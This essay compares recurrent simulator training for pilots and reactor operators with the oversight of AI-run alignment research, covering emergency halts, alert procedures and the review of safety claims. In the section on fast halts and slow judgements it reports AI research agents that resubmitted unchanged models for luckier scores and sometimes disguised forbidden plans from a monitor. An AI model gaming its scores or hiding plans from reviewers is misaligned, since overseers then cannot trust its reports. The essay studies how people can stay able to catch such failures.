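# Recurrent simulator training in aviation and nuclear power as a model for people who oversee automated alignment research

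## Why rare interventions need practice, and what overseers of automated alignment research do

In recurrent simulator training, people who are already qualified return to a simulator at set intervals to rehearse emergencies and show that they can still handle them. Regulators require it for airline pilots and for the licensed operators who run nuclear power plant control rooms, because real emergencies are too rare to keep them in practice. A pilot may fly a whole career without an engine failing on take-off.

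AI companies have begun to hand parts of their safety research to AI systems, and the people who supervise that research are in a somewhat similar position to pilots and reactor operators. The system seems to need little from them most of the time, but occasionally it goes wrong, and they have to notice and stop it. Whether they should train the same way depends on how well recurrent simulator training works in aviation and nuclear power, and on how similar the jobs are.

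### The irony of automation

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Engineers automate a process partly because they consider human operators slow and unreliable. But they can only automate what they understand well enough to specify, so the operator still has to watch the automatic system and take over when something happens that its designers did not foresee.

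Automation makes both of those tasks harder. Operators lose manual skill when they don't use it, and they also lose track of what the process is doing. Someone who has been controlling a plant by hand knows what state it is in and roughly what it will do next, while someone who has been watching dials has to work that out with the fault already developing. The automatic system also handles the easy cases, so operators face a harder mix of problems than before, with less practice.

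Bainbridge recommended that operators practice by taking manual control for a short time in each shift or, where that is impractical, by using a simulator. She concluded that the best automated systems, which hardly ever need a human, may need the most spending on human training. She also pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. Training therefore has to teach general strategies as well as set responses.

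The same irony applies to people who supervise AI agents (AI systems that carry out many steps of a task on their own), as Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026). They cite research on experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. The developers trusted the agent's stated plan as a guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its automatic tests. All of their other evidence supports Bainbridge's prediction, but it is suggestive rather than decisive, since much of it concerns tasks such as essay writing, which are very different from supervising research.

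### Simulators, fidelity and transfer

A training simulator imitates a real machine closely enough for people to practise without the danger or cost of using the real one. The trainee reads the displays and works the controls, and a computer calculates how the real machine would respond. An instructor can insert a fault, pause the exercise, or restart it.

Fidelity is how closely a simulator matches the real thing. Physical fidelity concerns look, feel and motion, while functional fidelity concerns the cues, decisions and consequences of the task. A simulator can have one without the other. A full-size replica cockpit with dead instruments has high physical fidelity but almost no functional fidelity. A plain desktop program has almost no physical fidelity, but its functional fidelity is high if a fuel leak shows up as a slow mismatch between two gauges and gets worse when the trainee opens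 the wrong valve.

Transfer is the effect of training in one setting on performance in another, ideally the real one. If pilots who have rehearsed an engine failure in a simulator keep a real aircraft straighter when an engine fails than pilots who have not rehearsed one, the training has transferred.

Researchers can seldom run that test because they cannot disable an airliner's engines for an experiment. Many settle for a quasi-transfer test, which also takes place in a simulator. They might train one group with the simulator's motion system off and another with it on, then test both groups with it on. The result is evidence of how pilots perform in the second simulator session, but researchers can only infer from it how they would perform in the aircraft.

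Negative transfer occurs when training makes real performance worse. For example, if the pedals in a simulator need a much harder push than those in the aircraft, a trainee who has practised pushing hard will confidently overcorrect in flight.

### Alignment research done by AI systems

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of making AI systems behave as intended and respond to human oversight. This takes work because developers train a modern AI model on examples and rewards instead of writing rules for its behaviour, and training can leave habits that nobody wanted. A model may state something it internally represents as false when a user presses it, or find a way to score well on a task without doing it. Alignment researchers measure such behaviour, devise training that reduces it, and check that the reduction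 is real.

In automated alignment research, AI systems do most of the work of reading the literature, proposing a method, writing the code, running the experiment and writing up the result. An overseer is a person responsible for checking that work and for rejecting or stopping it when it is wrong.

The best public figures on how much of the work machines already do come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It published them in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. They cover all of the company's AI research and development, with no separate number for alignment. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Claude "led" 26% of the work, and that more than 90% was at the level "AI collaborates" or higher. Leading means "completing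 most of the task end to end from a high-level ask", while a human supervises, corrects the course and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a person can do all three without understanding the work.

The share that Claude led had been under 1% in February, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude did not run fully on its own in any of the work that Anthropic measured. To get these numbers, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then studied how people and models carried out the tasks, and a separate copy of Claude graded the level of automation. Because the model graded its own share of the work, the 26% is better read as a rough estimate than as a precise figure.

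METR, an independent evaluator, gave a more cautious account after spending August to October 2026 inside Anthropic with access to internal data and staff. According to Globaia's summary, METR found that AI sped up progress mainly by assisting researchers, and that it could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. The two accounts are consistent if most of the work Claude leads is more routine, since Bainbridge would expect such work to be automated first.

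*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents tried to fix ten known alignment failures in small open models, including deception, flattering the user and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a shared survey of the literature, proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results. A monitor, also Claude, checked the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train the model, and a separate program scored the model.

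The score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For each benchmark (a standard test of one behaviour) it was

(score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before),

so a model that went from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1 had closed half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this number over three to five benchmarks. With a geometric mean, a method that leaves any one benchmark where it started gets zero overall, so an agent could not win by excelling at a single test. Any method that significantly damaged the model's general ability was out, whatever its score.

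The human participants were 28 researchers who had worked in technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They could use AI assistants to search for papers and write up the idea, but they had to come up with the concept themselves. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues implemented and scored each idea.

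On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. The 30 runs in which agents started from a human idea did about as well as 30 runs without one. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

The contest was uneven, though, and Chen and colleagues do not treat it as a direct comparison. The humans submitted one idea and never saw how it scored, while the agents could see their scores and try again. The automated figure is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and because the measurements are noisy, it partly reflects luck. Even so, AI agents can find workable fixes faster and more cheaply than people can when a failure has a good benchmark, but without one they have no score to improve.

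A later experiment in the same paper is closer to what a laboratory might do in practice. Over about 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 devised training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. The trained model scored 65% on an automated behavioural audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training.

Chen and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which humans choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for methods, and humans refine what the agents find. This may well be efficient, but it also takes away the trial and error by which researchers learn what a bad result looks like. Some researchers say this is already happening. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea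 what I've been up to anymore". These are anecdotes, but they come from the people who would be responsible for stepping in.

### Fast halts and slow judgements

An overseer can step in in two quite different ways, and the case for simulator training is not the same for both.

One intervention is to halt a running system. The most fully described example is OpenAI's, one of the safeguards it set out in November 2026 in *Managing frontier AI risk*. A central system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause the job. It covers all the company's research computing in which models generate output. OpenAI's page on the system, *Control Room*, adds that the models also stop if the system itself fails.

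The 35 seconds begin only after somebody has decided to act. Under the procedure that OpenAI published in August, automated monitors are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The highest-priority alerts page the safety, security and research teams, whose members may be asleep. They are expected to pause the activity if they cannot show conclusively within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anyone starts to pause the activity.

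The other kind of intervention is to conclude that a study does not support its safety claim. An overseer might receive the winning method for deception from the experiment above, with a good score and a clear write-up. Some of that score may be luck. The check for side effects covered only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction following, so it would miss damage elsewhere. Nobody tested whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks. The agent may also have cheated. A monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. In most of these cases the agent resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Chen and colleagues disclose all of this themselves, but an overseer cannot count on an AI researcher to do the same.

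Judgements of this kind may soon carry more weight. In September 2026, in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any large run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a frontier model. Ideally this would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in other safety-critical industries. Reviewers would need to read that argument and be willing to reject it if it fails.

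Only the fast halt resembles an emergency in a cockpit or control room. An alarm signals the need for it, there is little time to respond, the possible actions are few and known beforehand, and the result is visible almost at once. A company could rehearse it as soon as next week by paging staff with a false alarm at three in the morning. Pilots and operators would recognise the likely weaknesses, such as confusion over who has the authority to stop an expensive run, or reluctance to use that authority.

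The slow judgement has hardly any of these features. No alarm sounds, and a wrong approval looks just like a right one when it is made and may still look like one months later. There is less time pressure in any single case, but the number of cases creates a great deal. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week for further checks, and that about 50 of them reach a human. The work is closer to refereeing a paper than to flying. The two kinds of work overlap somewhat, since an operator with a dozen alarms sounding must also judge which fault would produce them all, though the operator at least knows that there is a fault.

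We therefore need evidence from aviation and nuclear power on whether scheduled simulator practice makes people better at handling real events that are rare and differ from the scenarios they practised, and if so, which skills improve. Well-drilled responses would help an overseer with the fast halt. The slow judgement requires noticing a problem without an alert, and it is much less obvious that a simulator can teach that.

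## How airlines train and check pilots

To fly passengers for a US airline, a pilot needs a licence and also a recent check, recent training and recent landings, each of which expires separately. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the time limits in Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations. Regulators came to doubt that a fixed list of exercises matched the ways modern airliners crash, so two reforms, one American and one international, let airlines replace much of the content of the training and checks.

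### One captain's year

A captain needs a proficiency check every year and, within six months of it, either a second check or an approved simulator course. The check usually takes place in a simulator, where the captain flies a set list of manoeuvres and emergencies for an examiner, whom the FAA calls a check pilot. The course includes at least four hours at the controls, with a briefing before and another after. LegalFix's *§ 121.441* requires other pilots, mostly first officers, to complete a proficiency check or a course built around a simulated airline flight every 24 months, and a check or any approved simulator course every 12 months.

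The captain must also pass a line check once a year during an ordinary flight. The check pilot must be currently qualified on the aircraft and the route, according to CustomsMobile's *§ 121.440*. A line check mostly tests routine work, because nothing needs to go wrong during the flight.

Under the recency rule, an airline pilot must also have made three takeoffs and three landings in a type of aircraft within the past 90 days to fly it for the airline. A short-haul pilot may do this in two days of work. Long-haul pilots fall short more easily because they make fewer flights and share the landings among a larger crew, but they can make up the number in a simulator.

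A pilot who completes a check or training a calendar month early or late is credited as if they had done it in the month it was due, so later due dates don't shift. Pilots therefore know when a check is coming, and they also know roughly what it will contain. Experimenters have since asked whether this inflates their results.

### Failing a check, or letting it lapse

A captain who botches a manoeuvre can still pass. The check pilot may stop to teach the captain, then ask him or her to repeat that manoeuvre and any others that now look doubtful. If the captain still cannot meet the standard, the airline may not use that captain on any Part 121 flight until he or she passes a proficiency check.

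Teaching on the spot avoids a second visit, but a pass then shows only that the pilot could fly everything by the end of the session, not whether the pilot could have done so the day before. This is a serious gap because the system is meant to keep pilots ready between sessions.

Airlines must also regularly analyse individual pilots' results, identify pilots with weak performances or several failures, and give them remedial training while tracking their progress. These requirements appear in *Subpart N—Training Program* of the eCFR, the government's continuously updated online copy of its regulations.

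A pilot who makes fewer than three landings in 90 days must regain recency under a check pilot's supervision. eCFR's *§ 121.439 Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings, including a takeoff with a simulated failure of the most critical engine, an instrument landing in the lowest visibility the airline is approved for, and a landing to a full stop. If the pilot does this in a simulator, qualified people must fill the other seats, and the crew must fly each circuit in full, so the instructor cannot reset the aircraft to the approach. The check pilot can ask for more before signing. A pilot who misses recurrent training or the proficiency check loses qualification and must retrain.

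Airlines supply their own check pilots, and the FAA approves them. The FAA's *Removal of Check Pilot Medical Certificate Requirement* (2024) describes their job as confirming that pilots are competent before they leave training and stay competent in service. Check pilots go through the same training and checks as the captains they examine. An FAA inspector or an authorised examiner on the airline's staff watches them at work at least once every 24 months. Those who work only in simulators must fly at least two real flights a year as crew or complete a programme of observing flights.

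An airline therefore largely assesses its own pilots, which gives it a reason to be lenient. It may also be tempted to rush them through training, which one rule discourages. Airlines may let a pilot who is ready skip the remaining hours of a flight course and go straight to the check. If pilots fail 20% of those checks at a training base over six months, the airline loses that freedom there until the FAA finds that the training has improved.

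The rules on recency, simulator courses and check pilots last changed in June 2024, according to the eCFR text of July 2026.

### Simulator levels and the 2013 rule on stalls

Most major US airlines do most or all of their training and checking in simulators, as the FAA noted in *Airmen certification*, a rule on how simulators qualify for use. The top category is the full flight simulator, an enclosed copy of one aircraft type's cockpit on a moving platform, which the FAA grades from Level A to Level D:

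| Level | Main features |
|---|---|
| A | Motion in three directions and a narrow view outside |
| B | As A, with realistic handling on and near the runway |
| C | Motion in all six directions and a wide view outside |
| D | As C, with realistic cockpit sound and vibration |

Level B is the lowest simulator level on which takeoffs and landings count towards the recency rule. The levels mostly reflect physical fidelity. The FAA approves each simulator, even a high-level one, only for a particular airline's programme, aircraft type and manoeuvre. The simulator must be tested every day before use, and instructors log each defect they find.

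Stalls show most clearly why approval has to be given manoeuvre by manoeuvre. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, even close to the ground. In an upset, the aircraft pitches or rolls far outside its normal range. After a run of accidents in which pilots mishandled stalls and upsets, the FAA (2013) required airlines to provide what it calls extended envelope training by March 2019.

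In a full flight simulator, pilots now have to practise recovering from stalls, upsets and bounced landings. They also have to fly by hand at very low speed, on instrument arrivals and departures, and with unreliable airspeed readings. They do these exercises both when they first qualify on an aircraft and in recurrent training. The rule also added half an hour of recurrent classroom work on stalls and upsets, and training in how to monitor the pilot who is flying.

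A simulator can teach stall recovery only if it behaves like the aircraft in a stall, and manufacturers have little flight data from so far outside normal operation. The FAA's later proposal, *Flight Simulation Training Device Qualification Standards*, listed deficiencies in the agency's own tests of simulators for full stalls, upsets, icing and gusty crosswinds. A simulator that recovers too easily could teach pilots to do too little in a real stall, a problem known as negative transfer. Partly for this reason, instructors and check pilots who work in simulators must now study the limits of the simulator's data and motion every year.

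The 2013 rule probably filled a real gap, since the FAA found 11 accidents between 1988 and 2009 that such training might have prevented or made less severe. It is also an example of how a fixed syllabus grows, because regulators add an exercise when crews crash in a new way but keep the old exercises.

### First-look testing in the Advanced Qualification Program

In 1990 the FAA introduced the Advanced Qualification Program, its first alternative to the fixed list. Airlines that volunteer for it may design their own training if they can show that it is at least as safe as training under the standard rules. FAA's *Advanced Qualification Program* (2017), the current guidance, bases the programme on the view that most accidents grow from a chain of errors in judgement, communication and coordination over the course of a flight. A test made up of separate manoeuvres never gives such a chain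 time to form.

An airline in the programme starts by breaking each job into tasks and asking two things about each. Would doing it badly endanger the flight? And do pilots keep it up through normal flying? The answers decide how often the task comes back:

| Critical to safety | Kept up in normal flying | What the airline must do |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Train or test every pilot every 12 months |
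| No | No | Train or test every pilot every 24 months |
| Yes | Yes | Test a sample every 12 months |
| No | Yes | Test a sample every 24 months |

An engine failure on takeoff would belong in the top row, and a normal landing in the third. Under this scheme, pilots use simulator time to practice what they don't get to practice in ordinary work, as Bainbridge's argument implies they should.

A recurrent training visit might last four days. In the classroom, pilots take a test of technical knowledge. They need 80% to pass and must then correct any wrong answers. In the simulator, the crew first practises separate manoeuvres, typically for two hours per pilot, repeating them as often as time allows. The next stage is line-oriented flight training, in which a full crew flies a realistic trip while the instructor introduces problems and lets them play out without interruption. The FAA's *Pilot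 Professional Development* (2020) also requires recurrent training to cover leadership and mentoring for captains. In the FAA's sample timetable for pilots who are new to an aircraft, a simulator day has a 90-minute briefing, four hours in the simulator and an hour of debriefing.

The visit ends with the line operational evaluation, a graded flight from takeoff to landing. It tests technical skill and crew resource management, meaning how well the crew members share work, pass on information and challenge each other's mistakes. Designers divide the flight into several "event sets", each built around a problem, and the evaluator grades each set. A crew fails if it does badly in more than a quarter of them. If there are seven, a crew that does badly in one may be allowed to repeat it at the end, without coaching, but a crew that does badly in two fails. A crew that crashes also fails, however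 well it did otherwise. Pilots who fail must retrain and fly another complete evaluation, and the airline then gives them more frequent training or checks.

This evaluation is more realistic than a string of manoeuvres, but crews take it after several days of practice, so, like the traditional check, it cannot show how much they had forgotten since last year.

First-look testing checks how well pilots have kept their skills since their last training. The airline lists manoeuvres in which pilots are likely to lose proficiency through lack of practice. Instructors are not allowed to brief these in advance, and they grade each pilot's first attempt before any practice. The manoeuvre can open the simulator session, follow a short warm-up on something else, or come during a simulated flight. Pilots cannot fail a first look, but those who fly the manoeuvre badly must train to proficiency on it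 before the final evaluation.

The FAA treats first-look grades mainly as a measure of how well an airline's pilots, as a group, retain a skill between sessions. It requires first-look testing when an airline wants longer gaps between sessions than the traditional rules allow, and recommends it to other airlines. Because a poor grade has no consequences for the pilot, instructors have little reason to inflate it. The test only partly surprises pilots, however, because they expect something to fail in the simulator and may well have studied the manuals the evening before.

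Grades for single items must be finer than pass or fail. On the FAA's sample scale, a 5 is excellent and a 1 means that the crew could have destroyed the aircraft. The important distinction is between a 3 and a 2. Crews with either grade deviate from the standard, but only those with a 3 notice and correct most of their errors. A 2 means that the crew flew safely but had no safety margin left.

Suppose the average first-look grade for a go-around on one engine (abandoning a landing and climbing away) falls from 4.1 to 3.4 in a year. The airline can add practice or repeat the manoeuvre sooner. If grades stay high, it can ask the FAA to extend the training cycle from 24 months to as many as 36. Each year the airline sends the FAA a report on what it learned from its data and changed. The two then meet to discuss the report and figures on whether different instructors grade alike. The FAA uses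 anonymous data to judge the programme rather than individual pilots.

With FAA approval, an airline may also replace scheduled line checks with random, unannounced ones. It must still check each captain at least once every 24 months and carry out at least half as many checks each year as it has captains.

### Evidence-based training

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air transport, set out the second, more far-reaching reform in *Manual of Evidence-based Training* (2013). ICAO argued that national rules still reflected the crashes of early jets, and that regulators had kept adding exercises until recurrent training became a matter of ticking boxes. Meanwhile, aircraft had become so reliable that many accidents involved aircraft with nothing wrong with them, and the next accident might be one that nobody had imagined.

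ICAO's solution is to train competencies, which are broad abilities such as communication, manual flying, decision-making and managing workload, and to use each scenario to practise them. A pilot who masters this limited set should be able to handle situations that training did not cover. This is an attractive answer to Bainbridge's point about faults nobody has thought of, but ICAO offers it as a principle, not as an experimental result. The data behind the programme describe what goes wrong in flight and do not compare pilots trained this way with pilots trained the old way.

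As a description of what goes wrong, the data are impressive. They cover:

- more than 3,000 accidents and incidents from US records between 1962 and 2010
- flight-recorder data from over 3 million flights
- about 10,000 flights on which an observer sat in the cockpit and noted problems, errors and how the crew dealt with them
- three years of results from airlines with advanced training programmes.

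The sources complement each other. Analysts can find an unstable approach in recorder data because they can define one in numbers beforehand, but the data don't show why the crew continued, which an observer can often explain.

To turn the evidence into a syllabus, ICAO's working group also asked experienced pilots to rate possible threats and errors for each phase of flight. They gave each one a score from 1 to 5 for likelihood, for severity and for the benefit of training, and the group multiplied the three:

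priority = likelihood × severity × training benefit.

Severity meant the most likely outcome for a pilot with no training in the event, not the worst conceivable one. An event scores 25 if a pilot meets it at most once in a career (likelihood 1), it would probably kill people (severity 5), and a pilot cannot cope with it untrained (training benefit 5). A yearly event (4) that slightly reduces safety margins (2) and responds a little to training (2) scores 16. The group kept every item that scored above the median if training had at least a moderate benefit. From the rest, it kept items with an above-median product of likelihood and severity, and then anything with a training benefit of 4 or 5. This last step keeps rare events that would otherwise drop off the list. The scores are still expert opinion, and pilots who have never met an event can only guess how much training would help.

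ICAO did this separately for different generations of aircraft, because a crew in a 1970s jet faces different problems from a crew in an Airbus A350. Airlines can use the ready-made programme for their aircraft's generation or adapt it using their own safety reports and flight data.

The programme also saves time by grouping malfunctions according to what they demand of the crew. Malfunctions in one group, such as a fire, need immediate action. Other groups involve complicated procedures, a loss of control response, missing instruments, or consequences that the crew must manage for the rest of the flight, as with a fuel leak. A crew that handles one malfunction in a group gets credit for the others, which again assumes that skill transfers within the group.

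Each visit to the simulator, or module, has three phases. In the evaluation phase, the crew flies a realistic trip while the instructor watches, plays the part of air traffic control or cabin crew, and normally does not teach or interrupt. In the manoeuvres phase, the crew practises difficult handling intensively. The last and longest phase returns to realistic flights, but the instructor steps in whenever it would help and concentrates on weaknesses seen in the evaluation. European airlines must hold at least six modules over three years, judging by *ORO.FC.231 Evidence-based training*, the UK CAA's version of the European rule. ICAO's model programme has 48 simulator hours per pilot over the same period, or eight hours for each of six modules.

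Evaluating first shows the instructor what the pilots can do before they have refreshed their skills, much like a first look but for a whole flight. It also leaves the rest of the visit for learning. ICAO thought that existing rules put too much emphasis on checking and that pilots learn better when they are not being tested. But if a pilot is still below standard in any competency at the end of the module, the airline should take that pilot off flying duty until they have had further training and passed another assessment.

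Grading a competency is harder than grading a manoeuvre, where the instructor can measure a deviation in feet or knots. ICAO defines each competency by behaviours that an instructor can see or hear. An instructor who marks a pilot below standard must name an observable behaviour that could have reduced safety. The instructor must also look for the root cause, since repeating a bad landing will not help much if it went wrong because two pilots misunderstood each other ten minutes earlier.

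ICAO lets each airline choose its grading scale. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses nine competencies and grades from 1 to 5, and expects instructors to give similar grades for the same performance, according to slides from EASA (2021). Before instructors may train or assess pilots under the programme, they must pass an assessment in which they run part of a module, according to EASA's *AMC and GM to Part-ORO of Regulation (EU) No 965/2012*. ICAO also calls for instructors to have refresher training every year and a new assessment every three years.

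The instructor starts the debriefing by announcing the result, so that the crew is not waiting for it, and then encourages the pilots to work out for themselves what they did and why. The pilots may watch a recording of the session, which the instructor deletes afterwards unless they agree to keep it.

Some European scenarios require a pilot to make a mistake on purpose so that the crew can practise catching it. EASA tells airlines to make sure this cannot become negative training, since a pilot who rehearses an error may learn it.

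Evidence-based training is voluntary for airlines in Europe, where its use remains uneven, according to the trade publisher Halldale in *CBTA/EBT implementation in Europe*. Before an airline can start, it has to train its instructors, get them to grade consistently and build a system for collecting results. The fixed list requires much less preparation.

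## How nuclear plants requalify operators

Reactor operators spend far more time in training than pilots do. At Southern Nuclear, which runs plants in Georgia and Alabama, operators spend one week in the classroom and simulator for every five weeks of work, according to the company's *National Safety Month*. That comes to roughly eight weeks of training a year. The company gives no separate figure for the simulator, but even a quarter of the total would be about 80 hours, compared with 16 hours a year for a pilot in ICAO's model programme. A plant with six crews can make time for this by keeping five on the rota and one in training.

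The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses operators, who may work a reactor's controls, and senior operators, who may also direct other operators. Each licence is valid at one named plant and lasts six years. To renew it, the holder must have kept up with requalification, the continuing training and tests that every licensed operator must complete. The rules are in Part 55 of the NRC's regulations, and many go back to the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island.

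Every member country of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that runs nuclear plants has a formal process for authorising control-room staff, and training these staff on simulators is standard worldwide, according to the IAEA's *Development, Use and Maintenance of Nuclear Power Plant Simulators* (2021). In the United States the regulator authorises operators, whereas in Britain the company that runs the plant authorises its own.

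### The two-year cycle

eCFR's *Subpart F—Licenses* requires each operator to complete a requalification programme, pass a comprehensive written examination and pass an annual operating test. Each programme lasts at most 24 months and the next must follow promptly, so requalification is continuous.

eCFR's *Part 55—Operators' Licenses* lists 14 topics that the written examination samples, among them the physics of the core, the emergency systems and the plant's procedures. It lists seven more for senior operators, including how to judge the state of the plant and choose the right procedure for it. The operating test, held partly in a simulator and partly on a walk through the plant, samples abilities such as recognising alarms, explaining instrument readings, keeping the reactor cool, and deciding whether to put the emergency plan into effect.

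Part 55 also lists 27 operations and events for operators to practise, as far as they apply to the plant's design:

| How often | Routine operations | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | Six, including start-up, shutdown and large changes of power | Six, including loss of coolant, electrical power or feedwater |
| Every two years | None | Fifteen, including a broken steam line, control rods that will not move, a failed nuclear instrument, and a fault in an automatic system that affects the nuclear reaction |

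Operators can do any of these in the simulator if they have not done them at the plant. A senior operator gets credit for directing an exercise as well as for working the controls.

A plant may replace the list and the prescribed lectures and evaluations with a programme of its own design if the NRC approves, much as an airline can under the FAA's Advanced Qualification Program. The plant must build that programme using a method called the systems approach to training.

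Operators who fail a test do not automatically lose their licence. The NRC may require them to complete more training, and to prove they have done so, before they return to licensed work. Plants on the default programme must offer a faster requalification course to anyone whose results clearly show they need it.

Plants normally write and grade these tests themselves, and the NRC accepts their report that an operator has passed. The NRC can also ask for copies of the tests or give the tests itself. Testing their own operators tempts plants to be lenient, just as using their own check pilots tempts airlines. The temptation is probably stronger for plants, because a plant cannot easily replace an operator who fails with someone from another plant, whose licence would not be valid there.

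### Keeping the test secret

Operators know that a test is due every year and roughly what it may cover, but they are not supposed to know which scenario they will get. The NRC forbids operators, applicants and plants to do anything that compromises a test. An action compromises a test, regardless of intent, if it affected how fairly and consistently the test was run, or would have done so had nobody caught it. The ban covers preparing and grading the test as well as running it.

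Suppose an instructor leaves next week's scenario on a shared printer, and a colleague finds it before any of the crews due for testing see it. Even if nobody cheated or gained anything and the plant writes a new scenario, the plant must treat the test as compromised if the crews would have read the original had the colleague not found it. Plants that maintain a simulator must also protect the integrity of tests given on it, which presumably includes protecting any scenarios saved on its computers.

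These precautions make a pass more informative, because a test on a fault the crew had rehearsed the day before would mostly measure memory rather than diagnosis. As with first-look testing, however, secrecy cannot make the fault a complete surprise.

### Seven shifts a quarter

The recency rule keeps operators familiar with the plant's normal operation. They must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a position that legally requires a licence and takes responsibility for its duties, so observing a colleague does not count.

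An operator who falls short must work at least 40 hours on shift under the direction of a licensed operator or senior operator, in the position he or she will return to. Those hours must include a complete tour of the plant and all required shift handovers. The plant must then certify that the operator's qualifications are current.

Pilots who are short of landings can make them up in a simulator, but lapsed reactor operators have to go back to the real control room. This makes sense because, in Bainbridge's terms, they have lost track of what the process is doing. Much of the knowledge they have lost is local and recent, such as which pump is out for repair and which alarm has been giving false readings, and a simulator cannot teach them that.

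The rule does very little for emergency skills. An operator could meet it by watching a reactor run steadily at full power for seven shifts, and might hardly touch the controls. Time on shift and time in the simulator therefore serve different purposes, and a regulator could not sensibly let an operator substitute one for the other.

### From a job analysis to a retraining decision

The NRC defines the systems approach to training as having five elements: the plant analyses the job, derives learning objectives from that analysis, designs and delivers training to meet the objectives, tests whether trainees have mastered them, and revises the training based on how people then perform at work. The approach is valuable because of the links between these steps, which are easiest to see with a single emergency action.

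In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of thin tubes inside vessels called steam generators. The heat boils a separate supply of water outside the tubes, and the steam drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water leaks into the steam side and may reach the open air. One of the crew's main tasks is then to work out which steam generator is leaking and close the valves that isolate it.

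The job analysis would list isolating a leaking steam generator among the operators' tasks. Analysts often decide what needs training by rating tasks for difficulty, importance and frequency. This task is fairly difficult, very important and extremely rare, so it belongs in both initial and continuing training. The analysts then break the task down. The cues might be a radiation alarm on one steam line and a water level that rises when it should be steady. The operator has to compare the steam generators, identify the leaking one and close its valves in order, and needs to know why the level is rising.

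The training staff next write a learning objective that states the conditions, the action and the standard. If the plant's safety analysis assumes that the crew will isolate the leak within 30 minutes, the objective could be that, given a broken tube at full power, the crew identifies and isolates the correct steam generator within 30 minutes without isolating a healthy one. This objective is also the pass criterion, and because the staff set it before they write a scenario, they cannot adjust it afterwards to suit the results.

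The scenario then has to make the crew show the skill. It might start at full power with one radiation monitor out for maintenance, so the crew must rely on the water levels. The leak starts small and grows. An instructor plays the worker the crew phones to check a valve. The IAEA's guidance on assessments covers the same parts of a scenario, including the initial conditions and instructions for role players, and includes a rehearsal by the assessors.

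Suppose five of the plant's six crews finish within 25 minutes, and the sixth takes 40 because it isolated the wrong steam generator first. The sixth crew needs more practice at diagnosis rather than at closing valves, and it should take another test with a different scenario. If four crews had been slow, the cause would more likely be a poor lesson or a confusing procedure, which the plant should fix before it blames the operators. The plant might also repeat the exercise every six months instead of once a year.

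The last element is the hardest to apply to emergencies. Supervisors can watch operators perform everyday tasks and report what they learn to the training staff. But hardly any operators will ever face a broken tube, so the plant has to judge its emergency training by simulator results and reports of events at other plants. The systems approach works well for deciding what to teach and noticing when the teaching has failed by its own standard. It gives much less assurance that the standard is right, or that a crew that meets it in the simulator would also meet it in the control room.

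### Grading crews and individuals

Control-room operators respond to an emergency as a team. One operator may watch the reactor while another handles the water supply, and a senior operator reads the procedure aloud and gives orders. The NRC therefore includes teamwork among the skills in the operating test. Each person must work with the team in a way that suits his or her position, follows the plant's procedures and complies with its licence.

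IAEA's guidance covers grades for both the crew and its individual members. Grading only the crew would let a strong member compensate for a weak one, while individual grades alone would miss crews whose members are each competent but do not talk to each other. The guidance also treats critical actions and safety-significant actions as separate categories, so a crew cannot make up for a dangerous omission with good work elsewhere. In the example, isolating the leaking steam generator would be an obvious choice for a critical action.

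Suppose an operator misreads the water levels and names the wrong steam generator, but a colleague objects and the crew isolates the right one in 20 minutes. The crew has shown good teamwork, but the operator's weakness still matters because the colleague may be absent next time. Assessors would have to pass the crew and retrain the operator. The walk through the plant helps reveal such weaknesses because each operator must answer an examiner's questions without the crew's help.

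The IAEA also links group results to deficiencies in the training programme. The same reasoning applies to the four slow crews, and US airlines use first-look grades similarly.

### Keeping the simulator like the plant

A plant-referenced simulator reproduces the control room, operating consoles and behaviour of one plant, and crews can use that plant's own procedures in it. An airline can use one simulator to train crews for hundreds of identical aircraft, but nuclear plants of the same design often differ in their panels and equipment, and each operator's licence is tied to one plant.

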